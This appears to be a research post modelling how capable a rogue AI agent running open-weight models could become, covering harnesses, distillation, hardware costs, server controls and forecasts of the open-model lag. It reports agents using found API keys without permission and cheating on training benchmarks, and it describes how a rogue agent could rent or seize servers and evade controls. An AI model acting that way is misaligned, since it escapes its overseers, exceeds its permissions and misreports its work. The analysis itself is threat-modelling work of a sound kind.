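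An older open model gained even more, though the two scores come from separate papers. Rank and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 in a general harness, no better than leaving the base models alone. The TrainExplorer comparison reports a score of 33.4 for GLM-4.7 when it used ANDES, a tool for creating training data.

These gains don't prove that a harness helps open models more than closed ones, because the comparison has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol in TrainExplorer, where it might have improved just as much. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the closed model GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7 in a general harness and 19.7 in Codex. The full gain from a harness counts when an agent has to reach a fixed level of capability, but it may not bring the agent any closer to beating defenders who use the same harness with a better model.

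### More computation per task

An agent on its own hardware can also retry a task or let each attempt run longer. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can improve this way without outside help. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 58% of a set of easy hacking puzzles in a single attempt. Eight hours on an H100 GPU, costing less than $36, raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which implies a success rate above 81%.

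The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure based on what had gone wrong, which worked better than simply trying again. But the improved agent could attempt each puzzle several times and the baseline agent only once, so much of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

Trying repeatedly helps only where failure has no consequences. An agent can attack a downloaded copy of a program as often as it likes, and it knows at once when an exploit works. But a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords.

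Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need on their professional-level puzzles. They modelled the chance of solving a puzzle within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, α equals 1. If they tend to fail for the same reason, α is smaller and each retry adds less. From the measured scores, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That may be feasible when searching downloaded code for flaws, but it would be very conspicuous on somebody else's network. When they instead had the model suggest several next actions at each step and choose the best, the score hardly rose.

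Giving a model more tokens for a single attempt can help more than letting it retry. A larger token limit raised GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to up to ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time from the same research. But GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, so a larger limit doesn't necessarily help an agent running on an open-weight model catch up with closed models that have the same limit.

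### Distillation and agents that still have a closed model

Distilling a closed model into an open one requires enough access to collect the closed model's answers, or records of tasks it completed, as training data. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. The factor was about 10 for a small model that learned from a larger model's detailed explanations. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% as much computation as the original training.

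gpt-oss gained nothing in a similar test. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful hacking runs by a precursor of o3, and its score did not improve. They then had gpt-oss reword the runs, so that the training text would be closer to what it normally writes, but that didn't help either. A likely explanation is that the small models of 2023 had much to learn from detailed explanations, whereas gpt-oss had already had extensive training in reasoning. One test in one domain can't rule out that other data would have worked.

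A mixed agent, which holds an open model but can also query a closed one, could turn temporary access into lasting ability mainly through distillation. While access lasts, the agent's peak ability can exceed the open model's ceiling. When the provider revokes access, copies that the closed model installed keep running, but making new ones depends on the open model's ability, which was much lower in the experiments by Air and colleagues.

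Any ability the agent gained with the closed model's help, such as by fine-tuning its own weights, counts toward m, so the ability it keeps after its access is revoked cannot exceed the ceiling. What the agent prepared with that help also doesn't improve when the closed model does, and software owners will eventually fix any flaws the agent has found.

During ten-hour runs in Rank and colleagues' tests, some agents found API keys, the passwords that give access to hosted models, and used them without permission to generate training data from closed models. The agents were working on a training task they had been assigned, but a rogue agent could do the same with any keys it found on a machine it had taken over.

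### What agents can improve without a team

PostTrainBench is also the best public evidence on agents that train models unaided. In March 2026, the best agent, running on Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the untrained base models. The base models scored 18.1 without training when they were shown a few solved examples, and the developers' official versions of the same models scored 51.1. The best agent running on an open-weight model was GLM-5, with 13.9, and Kimi K2.5 reached 10.3. GLM-5.2 later reached 39.0, a big advance, but it relied on a harness and a library that people had prepared.

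A rogue agent would normally download the finished version of a model, so it would start from the equivalent of 51.1. An agent that can't yet match the developer's general training would gain little by repeating it, but it could still improve a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. But these base models have at most 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuning a model hundreds of times larger takes far more hardware.

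Wei and colleagues came closer to having a model improve itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 33 of its own successful runs, which made it better at puzzles it had not seen. Five passes over the data worked well, but after ten its solutions had become less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. However, the researchers had set up the training procedure, and the model received an unambiguous signal when it solved a puzzle.

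An agent working alone would need a reliable signal of progress for everything it tried to improve. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions or submitted the developer's finished model as their own work. An agent that cheated on its own tests would measure an improvement that hadn't happened. Agents may quickly get better at training models, since *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks in bulk to teach them this skill.

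### Converting the gains into months

A compute-equivalent gain can also be expressed in months. If a method is worth a factor of c in training computation, and the frontier's effective computation grows by a factor of G each year, then

months recovered = 12 × ln(c) / ln(G)

If we assume that G is 10, the factor of 10 for learning from a larger model would be worth 12 months, and a factor of 5 would be worth 8.4 months. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods they surveyed exceeded 5, so on these figures a single method could erase today's lag. However, the figures describe past gains. Developers now train their models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so the measured scores already include most of those gains.

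The following estimates are more relevant to current models.

| Source of the gain | Months recovered | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking | About 0 | Gain within the margin of error, one 2025 model |
| Composer 2 on CursorBench | At least 3 | Developer's own scores, test close to the training |
| Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual | None visible | No closed models older than Opus 4.5 in the comparison |
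| Larger token limit in hacking | Up to 10 | Steady doubling every 5.7 months; closed models gain too |
| Fine-tuning by an agent alone | 0 to 1 | A judgement, with no direct measurement |

The ceiling formula works best when open and closed models are measured with equally good harnesses and equally generous token limits. Both F and the open model's score then include those gains, and m covers only what fine-tuning and distillation add. A reasonable range for m is 0 to 3 months for a well-funded team working on one skill. For an agent alone, it is probably 0 to 1 month, because the agent has less hardware and data, and no experiment has shown an agent improving a large, finished model across the skills that replication needs.

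Epoch AI puts the lag of open models at 6 to 7 months. Ignoring hardware losses, a team that made up three months in hacking would leave its model 3 to 4 months behind, while an agent working alone would still be 5 to 7 months behind. On a skill where the best open model trails by only three months, the team could bring it level with the released frontier.

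## What it takes to run the best open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it takes hardware that a rogue agent has to rent, buy or steal. An agent that can't get enough hardware has to run a smaller model, and the ability it loses is h, the last term in the ceiling formula. Memory is the main obstacle to running the largest models.

### Counting the memory

A model's memory needs come to

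memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each. If all of them were stored that way, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to cloud company Hyperstack's log of running the model, *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). About half of the difference is scaling factors, since the 4-bit format adds one for every 32 parameters. The rest comes from parts that Moonshot did not compress, including the attention layers and the image encoder, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

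A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, and one with eight H200s has about 1,130, so neither can hold Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the widely used inference server vLLM, puts the minimum at 16 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The model barely fits on a single server with eight B300s, which have even more memory. Two H200 servers should be enough in theory, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a command for that setup, but NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses four.

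Compressing the model to 2 bits per parameter would shrink it to about 700 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one H200 server. Compression that strong usually makes a model noticeably worse, so the agent would still lose ability.

Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100 cards in four servers. Each card had 78 gigabytes of memory available. The weights took 60 gigabytes, and working memory, which mostly holds the model's intermediate results for the text it is processing, took 7. About 10 stayed free. The weights took about 30% more space on each card than they would have if the file had been split evenly, probably because each card needs its own copy of some parts of the model.

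The file would have fit in the memory of 24 cards, but Hyperstack's method divides every layer equally among the cards, and the model's dimensions allow that only with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 cards. An agent may therefore need more hardware than the memory formula suggests.

### Why a sparse model still fills the memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and a router selects 16 of them for each token. Each token uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, so the model needs about as much computation as an ordinary 104-billion-parameter model. But the next token may need different experts, so all 896 in each of these layers have to be in memory.

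An agent could keep the experts on disk and load them as needed. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in every layer, which amount to about 25 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need 3.6 seconds to load them, so the model would generate about 1,000 tokens an hour. That is too slow for most of what a rogue agent has to do, such as breaking into a network before someone notices.

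### The ceiling with data-centre servers

An agent that can rent or seize several data-centre servers can run the best open model at full quality. Hyperstack ran it on four servers with H100s, which were several years old by then, and connected the servers with ordinary Ethernet instead of the special networking that large clusters use. Downloading the weights to all four took about 32 minutes, and the model was answering questions 11 minutes after the software started.

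Hyperstack's setup was much slower, producing 5.8 tokens per second for a single conversation, while vLLM reached 118 on 16 GB300s, which are among Nvidia's newest chips. vLLM reached 370 after adding a small model that guesses the next few tokens for Kimi K3 to check. Running a model slowly doesn't change its answers, so h is zero for tasks without a deadline. On these tasks, an agent with enough servers is limited only by the lag of open models, which is about three months in general ability and 6 to 7 months in hacking, minus whatever it gains from modification.

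An agent with a single H100 server can run models of up to roughly 1.1 trillion parameters at 4 bits. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, would fit. It came out about half a year before Kimi K3, so h is at most about six months in this case, and less if a better model of that size exists. The largest models may also keep growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had overtaken Kimi K3 by December 2026, may have different hardware needs.

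### The ceiling on consumer machines

Consumer graphics cards are much easier to get. Shops sell them, and they run in an ordinary computer. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, a January 2026 paper, puts the price of a high-end card at about $2,000, compared with $25,000 or more for an H100. The best consumer card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.6-27B's weights take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so they fit easily.

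In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It used four measures: two sets of exam questions, the Artificial Analysis index, and a ranking based on users' votes. On each measure, the lag is 6 to 8 months if counted from the first closed model in Epoch's data that scored at least as high as the best small model. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

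No newer measurement of this kind seems to exist, but two forecasts from 2026 give a rough estimate. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so this forecast implies a lag of about two years. Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level on their replication tests by the end of 2026 implies a lag of about one year.

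A reasonable guess is that models that run on consumer cards trail the frontier by a year in general ability, but six months is a safer assumption when estimating the most an agent could do. The best open models trail by about three months, so limiting an agent to consumer cards sets it back another 3 to 9 months. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an agent set back 9 months can complete hacking tasks only about a quarter as long as the best open models can.

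The loss may be smaller for replication itself, since Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as GPT-5.4 in Air and colleagues' experiments. But compressing the Qwen model to fit on a consumer graphics card could lower its success rate.

An agent could instead split Kimi K3 across many home computers, but the model would run slowly. Sixty RTX 5090s have 1,920 gigabytes in total, enough for the weights and some working memory, but every token would have to pass through all sixty machines in turn. At 30 milliseconds per connection, each token would take 1.8 seconds, a rate of 2,000 tokens an hour. If each machine is online 99% of the time and they fail independently, all sixty are online together only 55% of the time. Spare machines would help with failures but wouldn't reduce the delay, so an agent on consumer hardware would probably do better running a small model on each machine.

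### What $100,000 a month buys

GPU rental prices vary widely. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 per GPU-hour for a group of chips that includes the H100, and $5.45 for the newest chips, such as the B200 and B300. List prices for the H100 alone range from $1.99 to $12.29, according to IntuitionLabs. The table assumes $2.00, which is GMI Cloud's price and also the price per GPU of Hyperstack's 32-GPU cluster, which cost $64 an hour.

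| Model | H100s per copy | Cost for 30 days | Copies for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 32 | $46,080 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | 8 | $11,520 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | $2,880 | 34 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $1,440 | 69 |

A B300 server at the $5.45 median would cost $31,392 for 30 days, so the same budget would pay for three copies of Kimi K3. At the highest H100 list price, one copy on 32 H100s would cost $283,000. Hyperstack's price was also a spot rate, which means the provider can take the machines back at any time.

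A copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, so the number of copies in the table isn't the number of agents. Hyperstack's server accepted up to 49 requests at a time, but its working memory held only about 140,000 tokens. Forty-nine agents would have had fewer than 2,900 tokens each, far too few for a long task. If each agent needs 30,000 tokens, the server can handle four. Using the free memory on the cards could roughly triple that. Small models can also serve several agents per GPU, so the ratio of about 32 small copies to one large copy is more informative than the totals.

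### Many weak copies or a few strong ones

Suppose an agent can make either one attempt at a task with Kimi K3 or 32 attempts with Qwen3.6-27B. If Kimi K3 would succeed half the time, Qwen3.6-27B would need a success rate of only 2.1% per attempt to have the same chance of at least one success, provided that the attempts are independent.

But copies of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. Wallace and colleagues' formula allows for this by replacing k attempts with k^α. With an α of 0.5, chosen for illustration, 32 attempts are worth fewer than six independent ones, and the small model needs a success rate of 11.5% per attempt.

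Many weak copies are therefore better at sending fraudulent messages or trying the same simple flaw on thousands of machines, where a failed attempt matters little, while a few strong copies are better at long attacks, where one mistake can alert the defenders. The small model also spreads more easily because it can move to any machine with one suitable GPU. Kimi K3 needs a group of connected servers, and in Hyperstack's set-up each server has to download 1.56 terabytes.

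An agent could combine the two, as in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, where GLM-5.2 directed small Llama models on other machines. The whole group can then use a strong model while needing only one installation of it. But the group depends on that installation, much as an agent that uses an API depends on its provider.

### The price of a task

Renting a hosted model by the token costs much less than these monthly figures. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks would cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

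These are list prices, and AISI notes that real computing costs may vary, since it ran the open models through other providers. They also don't show what an agent would pay to host a model itself. A provider spreads the cost of its GPUs over many customers, while an agent that rents a server pays for every hour, including idle ones.

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. Running one request at 5.8 tokens per second, Hyperstack's $64-an-hour cluster would generate a million tokens for about $3,000. Even if all 49 requests ran at that speed, which is optimistic, a million tokens would cost $63. Newer chips are much cheaper for a single conversation. If GB300s rented for $5.45 an hour each, 16 of them generating 370 tokens per second would produce a million tokens for about $65.

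An agent on stolen hardware pays none of these costs, but it can use only a limited number of tokens before someone evicts it. An agent that does pay can afford some valuable work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. About 16 hours on Hyperstack's cluster costs the same amount.

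### Would controlling servers stop rogue agents?

The case for controlling servers is that the largest models need hardware that is hard to hide. An agent running Kimi K3 needs 32 connected H100s or a few of the newest servers. If it rents them, it has to make traceable payments of tens of thousands of dollars a month to a provider that can ask who the customer is. If it steals them, the owner loses the use of machines that rent for $64 an hour, which is hard to overlook.

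Scarcity also makes it harder for a rogue agent to rent hardware. In spring 2026, clusters were so hard to find that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting one to buying drugs. A provider with more customers than machines can turn away a customer it knows nothing about and still rent out its machines. Sarı's median price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 per GPU-hour between October 2024 and November 2026, so an agent that pays for its hardware also has to earn more to keep each copy running.

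However, the market is large and hard to police. Sarı tracks 75 providers, and a rogue agent needs only one that doesn't check its customers carefully. It could also pay a person to rent the servers, or use a company set up for the purpose. Thirty-two H100s are a lot for an individual but not for a start-up or a university group, so a rule strict enough to catch one copy of Kimi K3 would also apply to many legitimate customers. A shortage may make an agent harder to find if customers turn to resellers and informal deals.

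Consumer graphics cards are even harder to control. Millions of people own one, and governments would have to track ordinary retail sales to keep the cards away from an agent's helpers. Tracking sales also wouldn't stop an agent from taking over computers that people already own.

Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are meant to achieve. Shutting down every rogue agent would require cooperation from nearly every country and provider, and a few careful agents would probably still evade the controls. Limiting how many copies of the largest models agents can run is more realistic, because each additional copy requires more servers and money and gives investigators another chance to find the agent.

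Controls on servers could also force agents onto consumer hardware, where they would trail the frontier by about a year instead of three months. That benefit is temporary, because small models keep improving. If these models stay about nine months behind the best open models, a consumer graphics card will run a model as capable as Kimi K3 by around spring 2027.

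## Forecasting how the lag will change

Estimating what a rogue agent will be able to do a year from now requires predicting both the frontier and the lag. The lag depends on how much computing power open-weight developers have, how much they can copy from closed models, whether they publish what they build, and how fast the frontier moves. Most of the news in autumn 2026 pointed to a longer lag, although the best open model then trailed by only two to three months.

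### From a compute gap to a lag

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from a difference in spending on computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, and experiments use most of the compute that AI companies buy.

The conversion used earlier for compute-equivalent gains turns this difference into months. Suppose closed developers have c times as much compute as open ones, and copying from closed models is worth a factor of d to the open developers. Then

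lag in months = 12 × ln(c/d) / ln(G)

where G is the factor by which the frontier's effective computation grows each year. If G is 10, a tenfold compute gap with no copying gives a lag of 12 months. If copying is worth a factor of 4, the lag falls to 4.8 months, close to several of the estimates from 2026. The 4 is an assumption, since Epoch AI only guesses that copying makes up for a severalfold difference in compute.

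This model is crude, because some open developers are richer than MiniMax and Z.ai, and compute doesn't translate into ability at a fixed rate. It is still useful for judging how large a change would be needed to shift the lag. In the model, each doubling of the compute gap adds 3.6 months to the lag, and so does anything that halves the benefit of copying.

### Chips and rented data centres

US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese developers have been able to rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, says the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on these rentals. It cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

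Chinese chips can't yet replace the rented ones. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when running models. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips anyway. Developers can also smuggle chips or find other places to rent them. Epoch AI thinks China's chances of catching up in chip production grow over time, but that the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

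The effect of the rental rules will show up late. A model released in November 2026 finished most of its training before the rules tightened, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

According to Tom's Hardware, tighter chip supply and better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag to nine months, from three to six. The article doesn't give a source for the nine-month estimate, and some of its supporting evidence is weak. It presents Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in intelligence, but Epoch AI measured hacking ability. It also cites Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65 points to 47, on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. As the article acknowledges, Artificial Analysis had just changed how it calculates the index, so the new tests may explain part of open models' apparent decline relative to the frontier.

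The lag could still grow from three months to nine, but in the formula above that requires c/d to grow by a factor of 3.2. That is a large effect for one change in the rental rules, though it is less implausible if the benefit of distillation also shrinks.

The general lag can't reach nine months before June 2027, even if nobody releases a better open model, because closed models passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's measure on 1 September 2026. The hacking lag will reach nine months sooner, between mid-December and mid-January, unless someone releases a better open model. GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of mid-March to mid-April, counting back from Epoch AI's report in October.

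### The distillation dispute

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up. It could invent better methods than its richer rivals, but they employ at least as many talented researchers and can run more experiments. It could reimplement their published or leaked ideas, as a small academic team did when it nearly reproduced the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But rich developers can copy ideas too, so this does little to close the gap. The third way, distillation, is the only one that Epoch AI expects to help poorer developers much more than richer ones.

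The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on the gain from distillation, because other improvements contributed. Distillation also doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning.

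In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, which it said they had collected through about 24,000 fake accounts. Several leading Chinese developers deny that this kind of training, called distillation, explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts and queries, but it can't see how much the answers improved a rival's model, so those counts can't settle the dispute.

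Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. Closed developers also increasingly hide their models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that is especially useful as training data. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. Giving a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, may be the most effective defence, because it leaves distillers few ways to query the model.

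However, defences would have to stop nearly all of the traffic. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek R1's reasoning into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A defence that blocked 96% of that traffic would still let 4 billion tokens through. Teaching a model to carry out long tasks may take much more data than teaching it to reason about mathematics, so partial defences could still hinder the distillation of that ability.

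Kimi K3.1 Pro's timing suggests that open developers don't depend entirely on copying the newest closed model. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, so Moonshot had probably started training it before Fable 5.1 was available. Moonshot could still have distilled older models or added some of Fable 5.1's answers late in training.

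### Which models become public

A developer that keeps up with the frontier doesn't raise the ceiling for open-weight models if it keeps its weights private. The large version of Alibaba's Qwen 4 is available only through an API, and Google has published no successor to its open Gemma 4 since April. Companies also reverse their policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones and then said it would eventually publish open versions. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek released R1.

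If one company stops releasing open-weight models, it matters little when several others are close behind. In April 2026, Moonshot and Xiaomi shared the open-weight lead on the Intelligence Index, so either could have stopped without lowering the top open-weight score. By December, losing Moonshot would have mattered more.

Newer Western releases have not yet raised the top score among open-weight models. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on the same index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 20, the same as Alibaba's much older Qwen3.8-27B. A small model like this could matter to an agent on consumer hardware, which can't run Kimi.

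A company can also delay its weights or weaken the model before publishing it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's added safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anyone with the weights can also edit them, and Kumari describes a version that Anthropic altered to refuse less while keeping most of its normal abilities.

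Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing hacking-related data and practice tasks from its training but keeping general programming. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking benchmark, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Nobody has independently verified these figures. The weakened model still outperformed its predecessor.

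In the ceiling formula, this kind of filtering lengthens L for hacking but may also increase m. OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking probably failed because the model had already had extensive relevant training. A model whose developers deliberately left out such training has more to gain from it, and Kimi's general programming skill gives a well-funded team a good starting point. An agent working alone would find it harder than such a team to replace the missing data and practice tasks.

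Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. This commitment would stop it from releasing an open model that is better at hacking than the best existing models, but it allows the release of one that matches them.

### Laws in Beijing and Washington

China could lengthen the lag by restricting what its companies publish. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of advanced AI models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would fall under the rules if it met any one of three conditions:

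- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure training compute.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the global top ten on some mainstream measure of performance, safety, use or efficiency.

The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of the first amount, but Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit, and the ranking condition could cover almost any leading open model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on "important data". This is a legal term for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability.

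The draft treats open releases leniently. It would exempt technology that is already public and grant automatic licences for exports involving open-source development. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that such exports could proceed once registered. If the final rules keep this provision, developers would have more paperwork but would not necessarily wait longer.

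A temporary duty to register exports took effect with the draft rules. Moonshot nevertheless published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The exemption for public technology may even speed up some releases, since companies have a reason to publish before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk notes. The public comment period ended on 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

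Regulators may treat hacking ability more strictly than other abilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. If regulators applied these rules to general models that are good at hacking, the lag could grow in hacking while staying the same in other abilities.

Even if China stopped all new releases, the general lag would eventually stop growing. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December. If American developers stayed that far behind, their open models would match Kimi K3.1 Pro around the end of February 2027, and the lag would then stay near six months.

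The debate in Washington is about whether open models with strong hacking skills are too dangerous to publish. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models near the frontier in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defenders benefit too, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this benefit overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

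The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open models, including Chinese ones. If these reviews delay closed releases, they shorten the lag slightly. A ban on American open releases would currently have little effect on how capable the best open models are, because those models are Chinese.

### When the frontier pauses or speeds up

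A pause at the closed laboratories gives open models time to catch up, but the lag in months doesn't shrink immediately. Suppose the lag is six months and the frontier stands still for two. If open models keep improving, the gap in ability starts to shrink at once, but the best open model still matches a closed model from six months earlier until it reaches the level at which the frontier stopped. It reaches that level six months after the pause began, and the lag then falls to four months.

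The pause shrinks the lag by leaving the closed models that defenders use less capable than they would have been. It doesn't make rogue agents more capable, and it may even slow open models later, because their developers have fewer new ideas and answers to copy.

A developer can pause releases without pausing development. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, Claude Fable 5 followed about 114 days later. Delays like these shorten the lag that outsiders measure, but the developer can use the finished model in the meantime.

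AI systems that help with AI research could lengthen the lag, because frontier developers can run more copies of the best models, including some that nobody else has. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. Open developers can use AI for research too, so only the difference in benefit changes the lag. If that difference made closed developers' effective computation grow 20% faster each year than open developers', the lag would grow by about one month a year under the compute model. If it doubled closed developers' relative advantage each year, the lag would grow by 3.6 months a year.

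### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A six-month lag leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The table shows how many times longer the closed models' tasks are than the open-weight models', using the earlier formula for time horizons, 2^(L/d), where d is now the frontier's doubling time.

| Lag | Horizon doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
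| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 16.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

If closed models can complete 20-hour tasks and open models are six months behind, open models can complete 11-hour tasks when the task length models can handle doubles every seven months, but only 7-hour tasks when it doubles every four months. If the doubling time shortens, the lag has to shrink by the same proportion to keep the ratio between open and closed models' task lengths constant.

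AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking hasn't shrunk quite fast enough to stop the gap in ability from growing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, from June 2026. Over roughly the same period, its estimate of the doubling time for task length fell from 8 months to 4.7. The midpoints of the lag ranges imply that closed models could complete tasks 2.0 times as long as open models could in the earlier period and 2.3 times as long in the later one, even though the lag fell by almost a third. These numbers are rough, and part of the fall in the doubling time may reflect better measurement.

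If the frontier speeds up while the lag stays at six months, open models fall further behind the closed models that defenders use. Six months later, open models start to improve at the faster rate too. Some tasks, such as breaking into a server that nobody maintains, don't get harder when defenders improve. A rogue agent running on an open model can do these tasks sooner than it could have without the speedup, even though the gap is wider.

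### The case for convergence

SemiAnalysis makes the strongest empirical case that open models are catching up. It divides recent history into eras, each of which begins when a closed laboratory makes an advance that others then copy. The table shows how long open models took to match the closed model that started each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
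| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The time open models took to catch up roughly halved with each era. Another halving would bring it to about 2.4 months, but three eras is a small sample, and the figure for the last era depends on where that era begins. Open models took 6 months to beat GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' tests.

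Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the frontier, which has advanced by then. Closed developers released a new frontier model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals puts open models about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases behind, respectively. Open models now catch up in less time, but they are no fewer releases behind. Each release may now be a smaller improvement than before, so this doesn't prove that the gap in ability has stayed constant, but it weakens the claim that the gap is closing.

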